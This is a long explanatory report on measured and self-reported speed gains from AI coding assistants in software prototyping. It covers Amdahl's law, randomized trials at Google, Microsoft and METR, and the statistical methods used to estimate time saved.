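# Do AI Coding Assistants Shorten Prototyping Cycles? Measured and Reported Gains

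## What a prototyping iteration is and how its length can be measured

AI coding assistants are programs that write or change software code on request. The simplest finish a line as a programmer types, and the most capable can build a small application from a description in English. Many developers, designers and startup founders say that these tools let them build and try out product ideas much faster. This is hard to check because writing code is only one part of trying out an idea, and the same person can't do a task for the first time both with and without AI.

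A prototype is a version of a product built to learn something, such as whether it works or whether anyone wants it, and not yet intended for general use. It can be a paper sketch, a clickable mock-up or running software. *Lost in Code Generation* (Cito and Bork, 2025) describes prototypes as a way for developers and clients to explore requirements and test assumptions long before anyone engineers the full system.

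Cito and Bork also think AI has blurred the line between prototype and product. Their example is Leonel Acevedo, who had no technical background but built and launched an online subscription service within days by vibe coding, which means describing software to an AI tool and reading little or none of the resulting code. The service won paying customers, but then it struggled under load and attackers found ways around the subscription checks. Those few days could count as the time taken to build a prototype or to release an unfinished product, depending on what Acevedo wanted from the service. A dataset that only counts launches will not include that information.

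### Building, testing and deciding

In *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, a chapter on industrial experiments, Bohn and Lapré divide the prototyping cycle into designing the next version, building it, testing it and analysing the results. Three parts are enough here: building, testing and deciding. Building includes design and everything else needed to produce a version that someone can test. Testing means trying that version with users or in technical trials. Deciding means working out what the results imply and choosing what to do next. Effort already spent on a design can bias that choice by making people reluctant to drop it.

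An iteration lasts from the decision to try a version until the decision about what to do next, and building is only the first part. Bohn and Lapré define the speed of experimentation as the inverse of the time for the whole cycle, so days spent waiting for test users count as much as days spent programming. They add that short cycles help people remember why they ran the test, along with details they never wrote down.

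Suppose an iteration takes five working days, with two spent on coding and three on design, user tests and the discussion afterwards. If an AI tool makes the coding three times as fast, coding takes two-thirds of a day, but the whole iteration still takes about 3.7 days, only 27 percent less than before.

| Coding speed | Coding days | Other days | Whole iteration | Reduction | Iterations in 20 working days |
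|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 3 | 5 days | – | 4 |
| 2 times | 1 | 3 | 4 days | 20% | 5 |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 3 | 3.67 days | 27% | 5.5 |
| 10 times | 0.2 | 3 | 3.2 days | 36% | 6.3 |
| Instant | 0 | 3 | 3 days | 40% | 6.7 |

The general rule is Amdahl's law, which dates from 1967 and originally concerned computers with many processors. If coding takes a share f of the cycle and becomes s times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

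speed-up of the whole cycle = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If one step takes a fraction f of the total time, speeding up that step alone cannot speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1/(1 − f). In an example from *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, generating a candidate design takes 20 percent of the time. Making that step 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by a factor of only 1.235, and the limit for any speedup of that step is 1.25.

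The possible speedup therefore depends heavily on f, and estimates of f vary widely. In *Time Warp*, Kumar, Goel and colleagues (2025) surveyed 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 and found that coding took about 11 percent of the working week, slightly less than meetings. At that share, even instant coding would make the week's work only about 1.12 times as fast. But *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites this figure alongside a JetBrains survey in which 46 percent of developers spent more than 60 percent of their time on coding. That survey counted related work such as debugging as coding. A 60 percent share would limit the speedup to 2.5 times. Neither survey was about prototypes. A founder working alone on a first version probably spends a far larger share of the cycle on code than a Microsoft engineer does, and so has more to gain from faster coding.

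The formula also assumes that the other stages don't change. AI can speed those up too, by drafting a test plan or summarising user interviews, in which case f should include them. It can also create new work. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a trial by the AI evaluation group METR, researchers labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Build time includes all of these activities, so counting only the minutes spent typing code would overstate the time AI saves.

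Experience inside companies seems to fit the arithmetic, though the evidence is mostly observational. In *Towards an AI Software Factory for Data Systems* (2026), Pavlenko, Crivat and colleagues at Microsoft write that even a tenfold improvement in coding brings only modest end-to-end gains in software development, a point they use to introduce their own system for automating the other stages. At the favourable extreme, Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti report in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) that each iteration on one feature of an exam-grading program took minutes. The developer was also the program's user and the expert on grading, and so could judge each version immediately, whereas most teams have to wait for someone else to do so.

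A team can also use the time saved to try more designs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) pairs Amdahl's law with a counterpoint from 1988, Gustafson's law, under which people use extra capacity to take on more work in the same time. In the five-day example, a team that codes three times as fast could build three candidate designs in the usual two days and test them side by side. The iteration would be no shorter, but the team might learn much more from it.

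### Three generations of tools

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) sort coding tools into three generations. Autocomplete, which spread after the launch of GitHub Copilot in June 2022, suggests the next lines while the programmer types. From early 2025, developers could hand a task to an agent that edits files and runs the code while they watch and correct it. Agents that work alone, such as the one GitHub introduced in May 2025, complete a task and submit the finished change for review. The same product can often work either under supervision or alone. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, from which developers copied code by hand, arrived between autocomplete and agents.

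*Agentic Much?* (2026) defines a coding agent as a language model running in a loop with access to tools and a goal to complete. Such agents existed in 2023, but the best model at the time could resolve only 1.96 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software problems, according to *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026). Results from 2022 or 2023 therefore concern a rather different technology from today's, even when both are called "AI assistants".

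### Ways of finding a gain

Any claim of a speed-up compares how long the work took with how long it would have taken without the tool (the counterfactual). Researchers can't observe the counterfactual for the same piece of work, so they have to estimate it.

The easiest substitute to collect is a person's own estimate. One respondent in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (2026) reported completing a year's project in two months, from first plan to release. That may well be true, but the year is a memory or a guess. Answers to survey questions can also be ambiguous. Somebody who disagrees with the statement "AI improves my productivity" could mean that it makes no difference or that it does harm, and may be thinking of value when the researcher meant speed. Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and classed 71 percent of results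 based on perception as positive, against 55 percent of results based on objective measures. The two sets cover different outcomes and different studies, so the gap doesn't directly measure exaggeration, but it is a reason to keep self-reported and measured gains separate.

Another approach takes work that someone did with AI and estimates how long it would have taken by hand. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), an AI model made the estimate from records of seven staff members' sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and thinks the true gain in productivity is substantially lower. The AI's estimates are noisy, and Epoch AI, a research organisation, points out a deeper problem with a similar analysis of its own, which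 is that engineers without AI would have built less or built something else. If an agent takes one hour to make a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand, the engineer has saved 19 hours only if the dashboard was worth 20 hours of work. This problem is especially serious for prototypes, because many are built only because they take little time.

In METR's randomized trials, developers listed tasks they meant to do, and METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. With enough tasks, the two groups should differ on average only in whether AI was allowed, but with a limited number they can differ in other ways by chance. In the 2025 trial, the tasks with AI took 34 percent longer in the raw data, but they were also slightly harder, judging by forecasts the developers had made beforehand. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated slowdown to 19 percent.

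Chance is also why researchers publish a confidence interval, a range around an estimate that shows how far random variation could have moved it. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the usual 95 percent interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval for the 19 percent slowdown ran from 2 to 39 percent, so it included only slowdowns. For ten of the same developers who took part in a later trial, METR (2026) estimated that tasks with AI took 18 percent less time, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Because that interval includes zero, the data are consistent with a large gain, no effect or a small loss, and the 18 percent figure should be reported with its interval. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more.

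The main weakness of such trials is that people choose whether to take part and which tasks to submit, which confidence intervals don't account for. A selection effect is a distortion that arises because the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. In METR's later trial, some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If a developer has ten tasks, five that AI speeds up enormously and five where it makes no difference, and submits only the second five, even a flawlessly randomized trial will find no effect, because randomization cannot correct for tasks that were never submitted.

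Outside trials, researchers work with records of what people did anyway. Bohn and Lapré warn that a simple before-and-after comparison is weak because many other things change over time. Difference-in-differences accounts for some of these changes by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. For example, startups in fields where AI helps a lot might cut their time to launch from 12 months to 8, while startups in other fields go from 12 to 10. Cheaper hosting or a friendlier market might explain the two months that both groups gained, so the estimated gain from AI is the remaining two. The method's weakness is that it assumes both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Similar changes in earlier years make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it. If the less exposed group also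 uses some AI, the method tends to understate the gain.

A matched event study follows people from before they adopt a tool until well afterwards and pairs each with a similar person who did not adopt it. The main risk is that developers tend to pick up new tools when they are busy, so their output would have risen anyway. Demirer and colleagues, using GitHub records, therefore chose comparison developers who were also active on the matching date. They took those developers' records from exactly one year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters may now use AI without leaving a public trace. As a check, they ran the same analysis on two non-AI coding tools and found very small effects. This is reassuring, but developers who adopt an agent because a big project is about to start could still inflate the estimated effect.

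### Time saved, tasks completed and code written

Studies use "productivity" to mean different things, so even a sound comparison may not measure the relevant one. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 distinct measures across the 45 studies they reviewed. Those studies reported even task completion time in different forms, including seconds, hours, percentages and answers on a rating scale, so Wittig and colleagues could often compare only whether it went up or down.

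An iteration can be measured in labour time or elapsed time. If an agent runs for an hour while its user does something else, the user may have spent five minutes of labour, but the iteration has still grown by an hour. Some developers in METR's later trial found it hard to report their hours for this reason. Elapsed time is what matters for prototyping, and a study of labour saved can overestimate or underestimate the elapsed time saved.

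Counts of completed tasks are flawed in a different way because people change which tasks they do. To account for this, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers mainly about the value of their work with AI, since a shift in the mix of tasks can affect speed and value differently.

Code written is the furthest removed from iteration time. In Demirer and colleagues' estimates, developers who had adopted all three generations of tools produced 17.3 times as many lines of code, 2.8 times as many commits (recorded bundles of changes) and 1.3 times as many releases. Some of that gap may come from padding or from queues at later stages. But code output can outrun real gains even when every line is useful, because people shift their hours towards whatever has become cheap. In a July analysis of the AI company Anthropic, METR (2026) started from an eightfold rise in contributors' average code output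 and related it to the gain in their work as a whole:

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Here M is the rise in code output, g is the speed-up per hour of coding, U is the gain in everything the researcher produces, and σ measures how readily coding can replace other work. In an illustrative case, a researcher used to spend 40 percent of the week coding, the same share as in the five-day iteration, and σ is 2. If code output rises eightfold, coding is about 4.3 times as fast per hour and the researcher's total output is about 2.3 times as high. The rest of the eightfold rise comes from the researcher now coding for nearly three-quarters of the week. So 8, 4.3 and 2.3 can all be correct measures of the same tool's effect on one person's week.

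None of the three figures is an iteration time. Figures like these can count for or against the claim about prototyping only if we know what the researchers timed, whose work they timed, which tools those people used, and whether they were building a prototype.

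## Trials of coding assistants on set tasks and in firms

Early claims about AI and programming speed relied heavily on one result, a 55.8 percent cut in the time needed to write a small web server, reported by Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. They recruited 95 freelance programmers through the hiring site Upwork in May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot's general release. They gave a random 45 access to Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, while the other 50 could use anything else, including web search. Faster work paid more, from $20 for taking more than two and a half hours to $160 for finishing within half an hour.

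Timing ran from when a participant opened a personal copy of the project to when the code first passed all twelve tests. Among people who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group 161, which makes the Copilot group about 2.3 times as fast. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved is wide, from 21 to 89 percent. Thirty-five people in each group finished the task and the exit survey, so the averages leave out more than a quarter of those who started. The true gain is larger than the estimate if Copilot helped some weaker programmers finish who would otherwise have given up, and smaller if it drove some people to quit.

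The task was fairly close to building a first prototype, since each participant worked alone on a small program with hardly any existing code, and nobody had to maintain the result. But Peng and colleagues had already specified what the program should do, including which error code to return for each kind of bad request. They also supplied skeleton code and let participants see the tests, and the server didn't have to handle real network traffic. Somebody building a prototype usually has to work out what to build while building it, and has no test suite to show when it is finished. The measured time also ended at about the point where testing with users would begin. In the five-day iteration with two days of coding, a 55.8 percent saving on the coding would shorten the whole iteration by 22 percent, or by 8 to 36 percent across the confidence interval.

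Peng and colleagues also asked the Copilot group how much the tool had helped after an hour of use, and their average estimate was a 35 percent gain in productivity. The control group, who had only watched a one-minute advertisement for Copilot, gave the same average estimate of how much it would have helped them. Both estimates were below the measured gain.

Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub, which sells Copilot. That doesn't make the result wrong, but according to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), every study extending it to a broader population has produced a lower figure than GitHub's. METR's trial with experienced open-source developers found a 19 percent slowdown.

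### Work on a company's existing software

Most programmers in companies spend their time changing existing software. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, tested AI on this kind of work in a randomized trial with 96 Google engineers in the summer of 2024. Each engineer received ten files containing 474 lines of unfamiliar code and had to add a service that recorded messages from an invented product. This meant searching Google's internal code, editing several files, updating the tests and getting them all to pass. Half the engineers could use three AI features, which completed code, adapted pasted code to its new surroundings, and edited code in response to a written request.

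Engineers with AI averaged 96 minutes and those without it averaged 114, a difference of 16 percent. The trial's headline figure of 21 percent comes from a regression on the logarithm of time, which gives very slow engineers less weight. The regression also adjusts for seniority and daily hours of coding. Before that adjustment, the gap on the logarithmic scale was about 26 percent.

The adjustment matters because the two groups differed by chance. In the AI group, 44 percent of engineers normally coded for at least five hours a day, against 28 percent in the control group, and engineers who coded that much were about a third faster at the task regardless of AI. Once Paradis and colleagues allowed for this, the confidence interval ran from 40 percent less time to 3 percent more. The best estimate is a time saving of about a fifth, but the trial doesn't rule out no saving.

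Paradis and colleagues think their result differs from the 55.8 percent figure mainly because Upwork freelancers vary much more in skill than Google engineers do. The difference in tasks could explain the gap just as well. Much of the work at Google was learning the conventions of the company's own systems, and an AI feature that completes lines helps less with that. The Google task is probably the better guide of the two for a team prototyping a feature inside a large product, but it is a poor guide for a founder starting with no existing code.

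Experiments in firms can show whether people get more done over months of ordinary work, which a two-hour task can't. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed experiments with a total of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Microsoft and Accenture offered Copilot to a random group of developers and made the rest wait, while the manufacturer randomized the date on which each team got access. The main outcome was how many pull requests each developer completed per week. A pull request is a set of code changes submitted for colleagues to review and merge.

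Developers who used Copilot completed 26.08 percent more pull requests, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent. The separate estimates were 27 percent at Microsoft, 18 percent at Accenture and 54 percent at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* acknowledges in its published abstract that each experiment is noisy and that results vary between them. Accenture abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs hit 42 percent of the participants. Including it lowers the combined estimate to 21 percent.

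The estimate is imprecise even with nearly 5,000 developers. One reason is that most developers completed no pull requests in a typical week. Another is that many people ignored the offer. At Microsoft, only 8.5 percent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks, and the figure passed 40 percent only after two reminder emails months later. Cui and colleagues therefore compared everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not, and scaled up the difference to reflect how many people accepted. If an offer raises a group's average output by 4 percent and leads 40 percent of the group to use the tool, the estimated gain for users is 10 percent. The scaling also enlarges random error, which is why low uptake makes the estimate less precise.

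None of this measures time. If working hours and the size of a pull request stayed the same, 26 percent more pull requests would mean about 21 percent less time for each, close to the Google figure. On the same basis, Peng and colleagues' result would mean 126 percent more tasks. But developers may have worked longer or split their changes into smaller pieces, although Cui and colleagues argue that the usual size of a pull request is fairly stable within a firm.

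They also found that Copilot users compiled their code 38 percent more often, and that at Accenture a smaller share of those attempts succeeded. This may be because people accepted suggestions and ran them to see whether they worked, which would be a bad sign in mature software but is a sensible way to write a prototype. It is unclear from the counts whether a team tried more versions of a product or only delivered one version in more pieces.

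### What people wrote and what the logs recorded

In summer 2023, Butler, Suh and colleagues (*Dear Diary*, 2024) randomly assigned engineers new to Copilot at a large software company either to use it for three weeks or to go without AI tools. A third group, who already used Copilot, carried on as before. Participants filled in a short diary each working day, and the company's systems recorded their code changes, pull requests and time spent in programming tools.

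The written comments were mostly favourable. When Butler and colleagues asked how AI had changed the way people worked, the most common answer was that it saved time or raised productivity, and one participant estimated the gain at 50 percent in a diary entry. Others disagreed, including an engineer who complained that Copilot "slows me down and gets in the way". According to the results section, the researchers sorted 99 written answers into 129 remarks, 84 percent of which were positive. The paper's abstract presents this figure as the share of participants who reported positive changes, but a person who mentioned three benefits could count three times.

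Butler and colleagues used difference-in-differences to compare the three weeks with the six weeks before them, and found no statistically significant change in any measure in the logs. They estimated a negligible difference of 0.1 pull requests between the Copilot group and the control group, and slightly less time in programming tools for the Copilot group.

The logs are too weak to show that the engineers were mistaken about Copilot's benefits. After the researchers removed people who had broken the rules or dropped out, 64 remained in the two randomized groups. Cui and colleagues studied 1,746 developers at Microsoft for eight months and still got a standard error of 13 percentage points, so a three-week trial with 64 people could easily miss a gain of 26 percent. Removing rule-breakers after randomization also weakens the comparison, because engineers who had a busy month of coding may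 have been more likely to use Copilot as instructed.

Both records could also be accurate. Many diary entries describe days of meetings, planning or email with no coding. Others describe quicker documentation, or answers that would have taken a long web search. These savings might be real without leading to more pull requests. An engineer who saves 20 minutes on documentation and spends them in a design meeting would be right to report a gain, but it would not appear in the logs.

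### The next person to change the code

The trials so far cover one round of work, but a prototype normally goes through several, and each tends to build on the last one's code. If AI produces code that is hard to change, time saved in the first round could be lost in the second. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Echoes of AI*. Between October 2024 and January 2025, 151 people, nearly all professional developers, worked on a small Java web application for finding recipes.

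In the first phase, participants added a feature to the application, some with AI assistants and some without. The median time was 30.7 percent shorter with AI. Borg and colleagues call this result observational because they did not assign AI at random. They put people who already liked working with AI in the AI group, partly so that participants would follow the instructions. The groups therefore differed in other ways too, and the AI group included rather more Java beginners. Only about a third of the people invited submitted a working solution, so the result also leaves out everyone who lost interest or got stuck.

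Some of the free-text comments are more directly relevant to prototyping than the times are. Twenty-five comments described trouble setting up the project, such as getting the right versions of Java and the database, and only one came from someone using AI. Setup is often a large part of the build time for a small prototype. Several experienced developers who had not used Java for years found AI most useful for orienting themselves.

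The second phase was a randomized trial. Seventy-five new participants, all working without AI, added another feature to the first group's solutions. They were randomly assigned code written with AI or code written without it. The median time was 136 minutes for the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes for the rest. The times varied so much that the 95 percent interval for the difference ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower with AI-assisted code, so the trial does not establish an advantage for AI. Automated scores for code quality, on a scale from 1 to 10, were almost identical, at 8.49 and 8.44.

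This is mildly good news for someone planning a second iteration, because the trial found no sign that AI-assisted code took longer to change. It can't rule out a moderate slowdown, since 38 minutes is more than a fifth of the comparison group's median time, and Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 people in this phase but got only 75. The times are also inexact. Almost half of all participants took breaks, so the researchers replaced 67 recorded times across both phases with the participants' own estimates.

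The setting also differs from prototyping in ways that could matter. The person who changes a prototype often built it, and will usually have AI for the second round as well. The first-phase developers were mostly professionals who could read the AI's code, whereas someone who is vibe coding may never look at it. One round of changes to a small application is also little evidence of how the tenth round would go on a prototype that has kept growing. Borg and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues of 806 GitHub projects, in which adopting the AI code editor Cursor brought faster development and a substantial rise in code complexity.

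*Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) measured how Copilot affected participants' speed and their understanding of the code. They spent 30 minutes adding a feature to an existing program without Copilot, then 30 minutes adding another with it, and answered questions about the program after each round. They worked faster with Copilot but did not understand the code any better. Everyone did the round without Copilot first, so practice may explain some of the extra speed. That order also makes the lack of improvement in understanding more surprising, since participants had spent longer with the program by the end of the second round. A builder who doesn't understand the first version may find it harder to judge how much work a proposed change would take, and so to decide what to try next.

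The main estimates from these trials are easier to compare side by side.

| Trial | Start and tools | Work | Difference with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 2022, code completion | Small server, nearly from scratch | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Cui and colleagues | 2022–23, code completion | Ordinary company work | 26% more pull requests | 6% to 46% more |
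| Butler and colleagues | 2023, Copilot | Ordinary company work | No significant change in logs | – |
| Paradis and colleagues | 2024, completion and editing | Change to existing code | 21% less time, adjusted | 40% less to 3% more |
| Borg and colleagues, first phase | 2024, mostly completion and chat | New feature in a small application | 31% less time, not randomized | – |
| Borg and colleagues, second phase | No AI in this phase | Further change to the first-phase code | 37 minutes less on AI-assisted code | 90 minutes less to 38 more |

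All of these results predate the wide use of coding agents, so the percentages may be far too low for a small new application today. They still show how much the estimate depends on the task and on the method of measurement, and newer tools don't remove that dependence.

### Whole applications from newer tools

*Generation of Web Apps with Agentic IDEs* (2026) timed three agent tools, Copilot, Cursor and Windsurf, as they generated the same set of web applications. Cursor was fastest, averaging 6 minutes 33 seconds. The quickest single result was a file-hosting application in 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the slowest was a task queue manager, which took Windsurf 20 minutes 31 seconds. All three tools produced a real-time chat application in under nine minutes. In the 2022 trial, a freelancer with Copilot needed 71 minutes for a toy server that didn't connect to a network, but the task was different,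 so a direct comparison would be unfair.

These build times are for applications very like prototypes, and they are short enough that coding could take up almost none of an iteration. But they compare the tools with each other, not with people building the same applications by hand, so they don't measure how much time the tools save. The researchers already knew which applications they wanted, and they timed generation separately from a person's check of each application against a fixed list of requirements. Testing whether anyone wants an application is different from checking that it does what somebody asked for, and probably takes longer.

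Studies of people have the same problem when every participant uses AI. In *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), ten experienced developers used Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an unfamiliar application for recording golf rounds. The researchers timed each task from when the developer was ready until the required tests passed, and limited the session to two hours and 15 minutes. The timing was careful and the tools were recent, but nobody worked without AI, so the study can't show how much time the tools saved. The developers also worked on an existing application rather than building a new one.

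Hackathons, where teams build something in a day or a weekend, come closer to prototyping. *Can you feel the vibes?* (2025) studied a vibe-coding hackathon for novices, where nearly all teams finished with a working prototype that had some bugs. Sixty-six percent of survey respondents felt that AI had freed up time, and 40 percent agreed that the code was good and maintainable. More respondents strongly intended to use AI for prototyping than for programming in general.

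Because a hackathon has a fixed deadline, every team takes about the same time whatever tools it uses. Any gain from AI would have to be a more complete prototype or more ideas tried, and measuring it would require a comparison with similar teams working without AI. Novices probably couldn't have built working software without AI, so a percentage reduction in time means little for them.

The deadline also limits the later parts of the iteration. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026), based on accounts from participants in four hackathon teams, found that time pressure and limited subject knowledge restricted how well people could check AI output. In *Code for All* (2026), participants in another vibe-coding hackathon rated the helpfulness of the event as a whole at 4.68 out of 5, so the score does not show whether they built prototypes faster.

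*A Lean and Spec-Driven AI-Assisted Software Development Lifecycle for Applied AI Education* (2026) reports that students on a course at FHNW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, could generally produce working software with coding agents after a fairly short adjustment period. The teachers then introduced a more structured process because they also wanted students to be able to trace requirements, test properly and deploy what they had built. A prototype may need very little of that, so a course that aims at deployable software could understate AI's usefulness for prototyping.

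The review *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (2026) drew on 144 sources to compare audiences and types of task, but found the evidence on tasks too limited to show which ones vibe coding suits better. AI could plausibly speed up building new applications more than changing old ones. The older trials tend to support this, but they differ from one another in too many other ways to settle it.

### When requirements come from a conversation

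Nearly all the timed tasks above began with written instructions, but prototypes more often begin with a conversation in which someone who can't program describes a problem. A trial from August 2026, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett et al., 2026), builds this difference into its design. Bennett and colleagues registered a one-day experiment with employees of a major IT services firm in India. They randomized 6,806 people and expected about 5,000 to attend.

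Participants added features to an internal document-management application in two blocks of three and a half hours, with seven tasks in each. They were randomly assigned to work with no AI, with Copilot limited to a smaller Claude model, or with Copilot and a choice of stronger models. In one block, a formal specification stated every rule. In the other, participants had to find the same requirements scattered through the transcript of an interview with a colleague who was not a programmer.

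The researchers predict that AI will help less when the requirements come as an interview transcript, especially with the stronger models. If they are right, trials with tidy instructions have overstated how much AI helps early in a prototype, when much of the effort goes into finding out what somebody means. If the models instead handle rambling interviews as well as specifications, AI may be saving time on design as well as on coding. Either result would be useful because the older trials left this early work out of the time they measured.

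The comparison still has limits. Each transcript contains everything needed to pass the tests, whereas a real client often leaves things out or changes their mind after seeing the first version. Participants can't ask follow-up questions. The tasks are all changes to an existing application. The researchers also removed any task that the strongest model solved on its first attempt when given the formal specification, so the remaining tasks are harder for AI than an ordinary selection would be.

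The trial also measures how many tests people's code passes in a fixed time, not how long they take. All employees without coding jobs, such as sales staff, get some form of AI, and their score without it is assumed to be zero. That is probably close to the truth, but it means that their whole score counts as an effect of AI. The registry entry was last updated on 10 August 2026, two days after the experiment ended, and contains no results.

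## The METR trials: what developers believed and what the clock showed

In most of the trials above, researchers chose a task and timed people on it. METR ran two trials on work that developers already planned to do on their own projects. In the earlier trial, it also asked developers how much time they thought AI had saved, so their estimates can be compared directly with the recorded times.

### The early-2025 trial, step by step

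For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, METR recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split anything longer than two hours into smaller pieces where possible. The developer then forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random, with even odds, whether to allow AI for the task. If it did, the developer could use any AI tool, or none if AI seemed unlikely to help. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were then among the best at coding.

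Developers did the tasks in any order they chose and usually recorded their screens. They submitted each change to the project for review, made any corrections the reviewer requested, and wrote down how long they had worked on the task before and after the review. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden. The average task took two hours.

METR fixed the list of tasks before randomly assigning them, so nobody could make AI look better by splitting the same work into more pieces, as can happen when pull requests are counted. Developers could still do more within a task. With AI, they wrote 47 percent more code per forecast hour, though a difference of that size could easily be chance. If the extra code was useful, some of the extra time went into useful work. But if this explained the slowdown, the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have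 slowed down more than the others, and they slowed down less.

METR estimated the effect of AI with a regression:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if METR allowed AI and 0 if it didn't, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The constant α sets the baseline, δ measures how closely actual times follow the forecasts, and ε is the variation the other terms don't explain. Including F corrects for any difference in difficulty between the two groups of tasks. A β of about 0.17 corresponds to 19 percent more time with AI, because e^0.17 is about 1.19.

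### Believed time and recorded time

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. The recorded times showed an estimated slowdown of 19 percent.

Outside experts were even further off. METR described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would reduce the time developers took by 39 percent, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

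The developers badly misjudged the effect of AI on their own work because they could only guess how long a task would have taken without it. They were still fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't, where 1 is a perfect match.

The times in this trial came mostly from the developers' own notes of how long they had worked. METR checked these notes against screen recordings. For the tasks it checked, the slowdown was 24 percent based on the notes and 25 percent based on the recordings. The developers therefore reported their hours accurately but misjudged how much time AI had saved them. For claims about prototyping too, a founder's log of when work started and stopped deserves much more trust than the founder's estimate of how long the work would have taken without AI.

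Some developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor, and METR thinks they were probably getting some value from it besides the time they believed they were saving. Someone who codes on weekends might reasonably use it because it makes the work more enjoyable, but that doesn't shorten an iteration.

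### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR looked into 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. It calls this evidence speculative, because splitting 246 tasks into smaller groups leaves few in each.

Over-optimism is one of the five factors. The developers could have gone back to working by hand at any time if they had noticed that AI was slowing them down, but they believed it was helping.

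The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the changes Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code, and 56 percent said they often had to make major corrections. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the work and doing it by hand. In the screen recordings, reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9 percent of the time on tasks where AI was allowed, and waiting for output took another 4 percent.

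The other three explanations concern the projects and how well the developers knew them. The slowdown was larger on the kinds of tasks a developer had done many times before. AI was more helpful on unfamiliar tasks, and one developer thought that writing a particular kind of automated script for the first time would have taken three more hours without it. Developers also found that AI performed badly on very large codebases. It also didn't have access to unwritten knowledge about the code, such as why an odd-looking line had to stay for compatibility with older versions.

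Most of this applies weakly or not at all to a new prototype. There is little old code to break, there are few unwritten rules, and often nobody reviews the result. METR says its findings are consistent with substantial speedups on small greenfield projects or in unfamiliar code, but the trial did not measure such projects.

In the same paper, METR reported preliminary evidence that agents running alone on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often get the core of a task right in several of these projects, but left out documentation or important tests, or didn't follow style rules. Maintainers of a mature project would consider such a change unfinished, but it may be enough for someone who wants to show an idea to a few potential users. Another participant, who maintains a project of about a million lines, lost a lot of time to AI code that didn't follow the project's conventions, and said this would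 hardly matter in something new or disposable.

The data don't establish whether lack of practice with the tools caused the slowdown, a popular explanation given that only 44 percent of the developers had used Cursor before. METR found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours of use. Only one developer appeared to have more than 50 hours of experience, and that person seemed to be about 25 percent faster with AI. After METR put the paper online, a second developer reported more than 100 hours of experience before the trial. Including that person's tasks brings the estimated speedup for experienced users to roughly zero.

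### How far one trial can go

The interval around the 19 percent slowdown, from 2 to 39 percent, accounts for random variation among tasks like these, but not for how the result might differ if the trial were repeated with other developers, projects and tools. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* tries to account for that too, by treating any trial's result as the sum of an average effect across all such trials, a deviation specific to that trial, and random error.

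A single trial can't show how much trials differ from one another, so the reanalysis takes that information from collections of medical and economic trials. It estimates a 66 to 79 percent probability, depending on the assumptions, that AI slows developers on average across trials like METR's. Under one set of assumptions from economics, the average effect could plausibly range from 55 percent less time to 193 percent more. The estimate for METR's own trial changes by only one or two percentage points.

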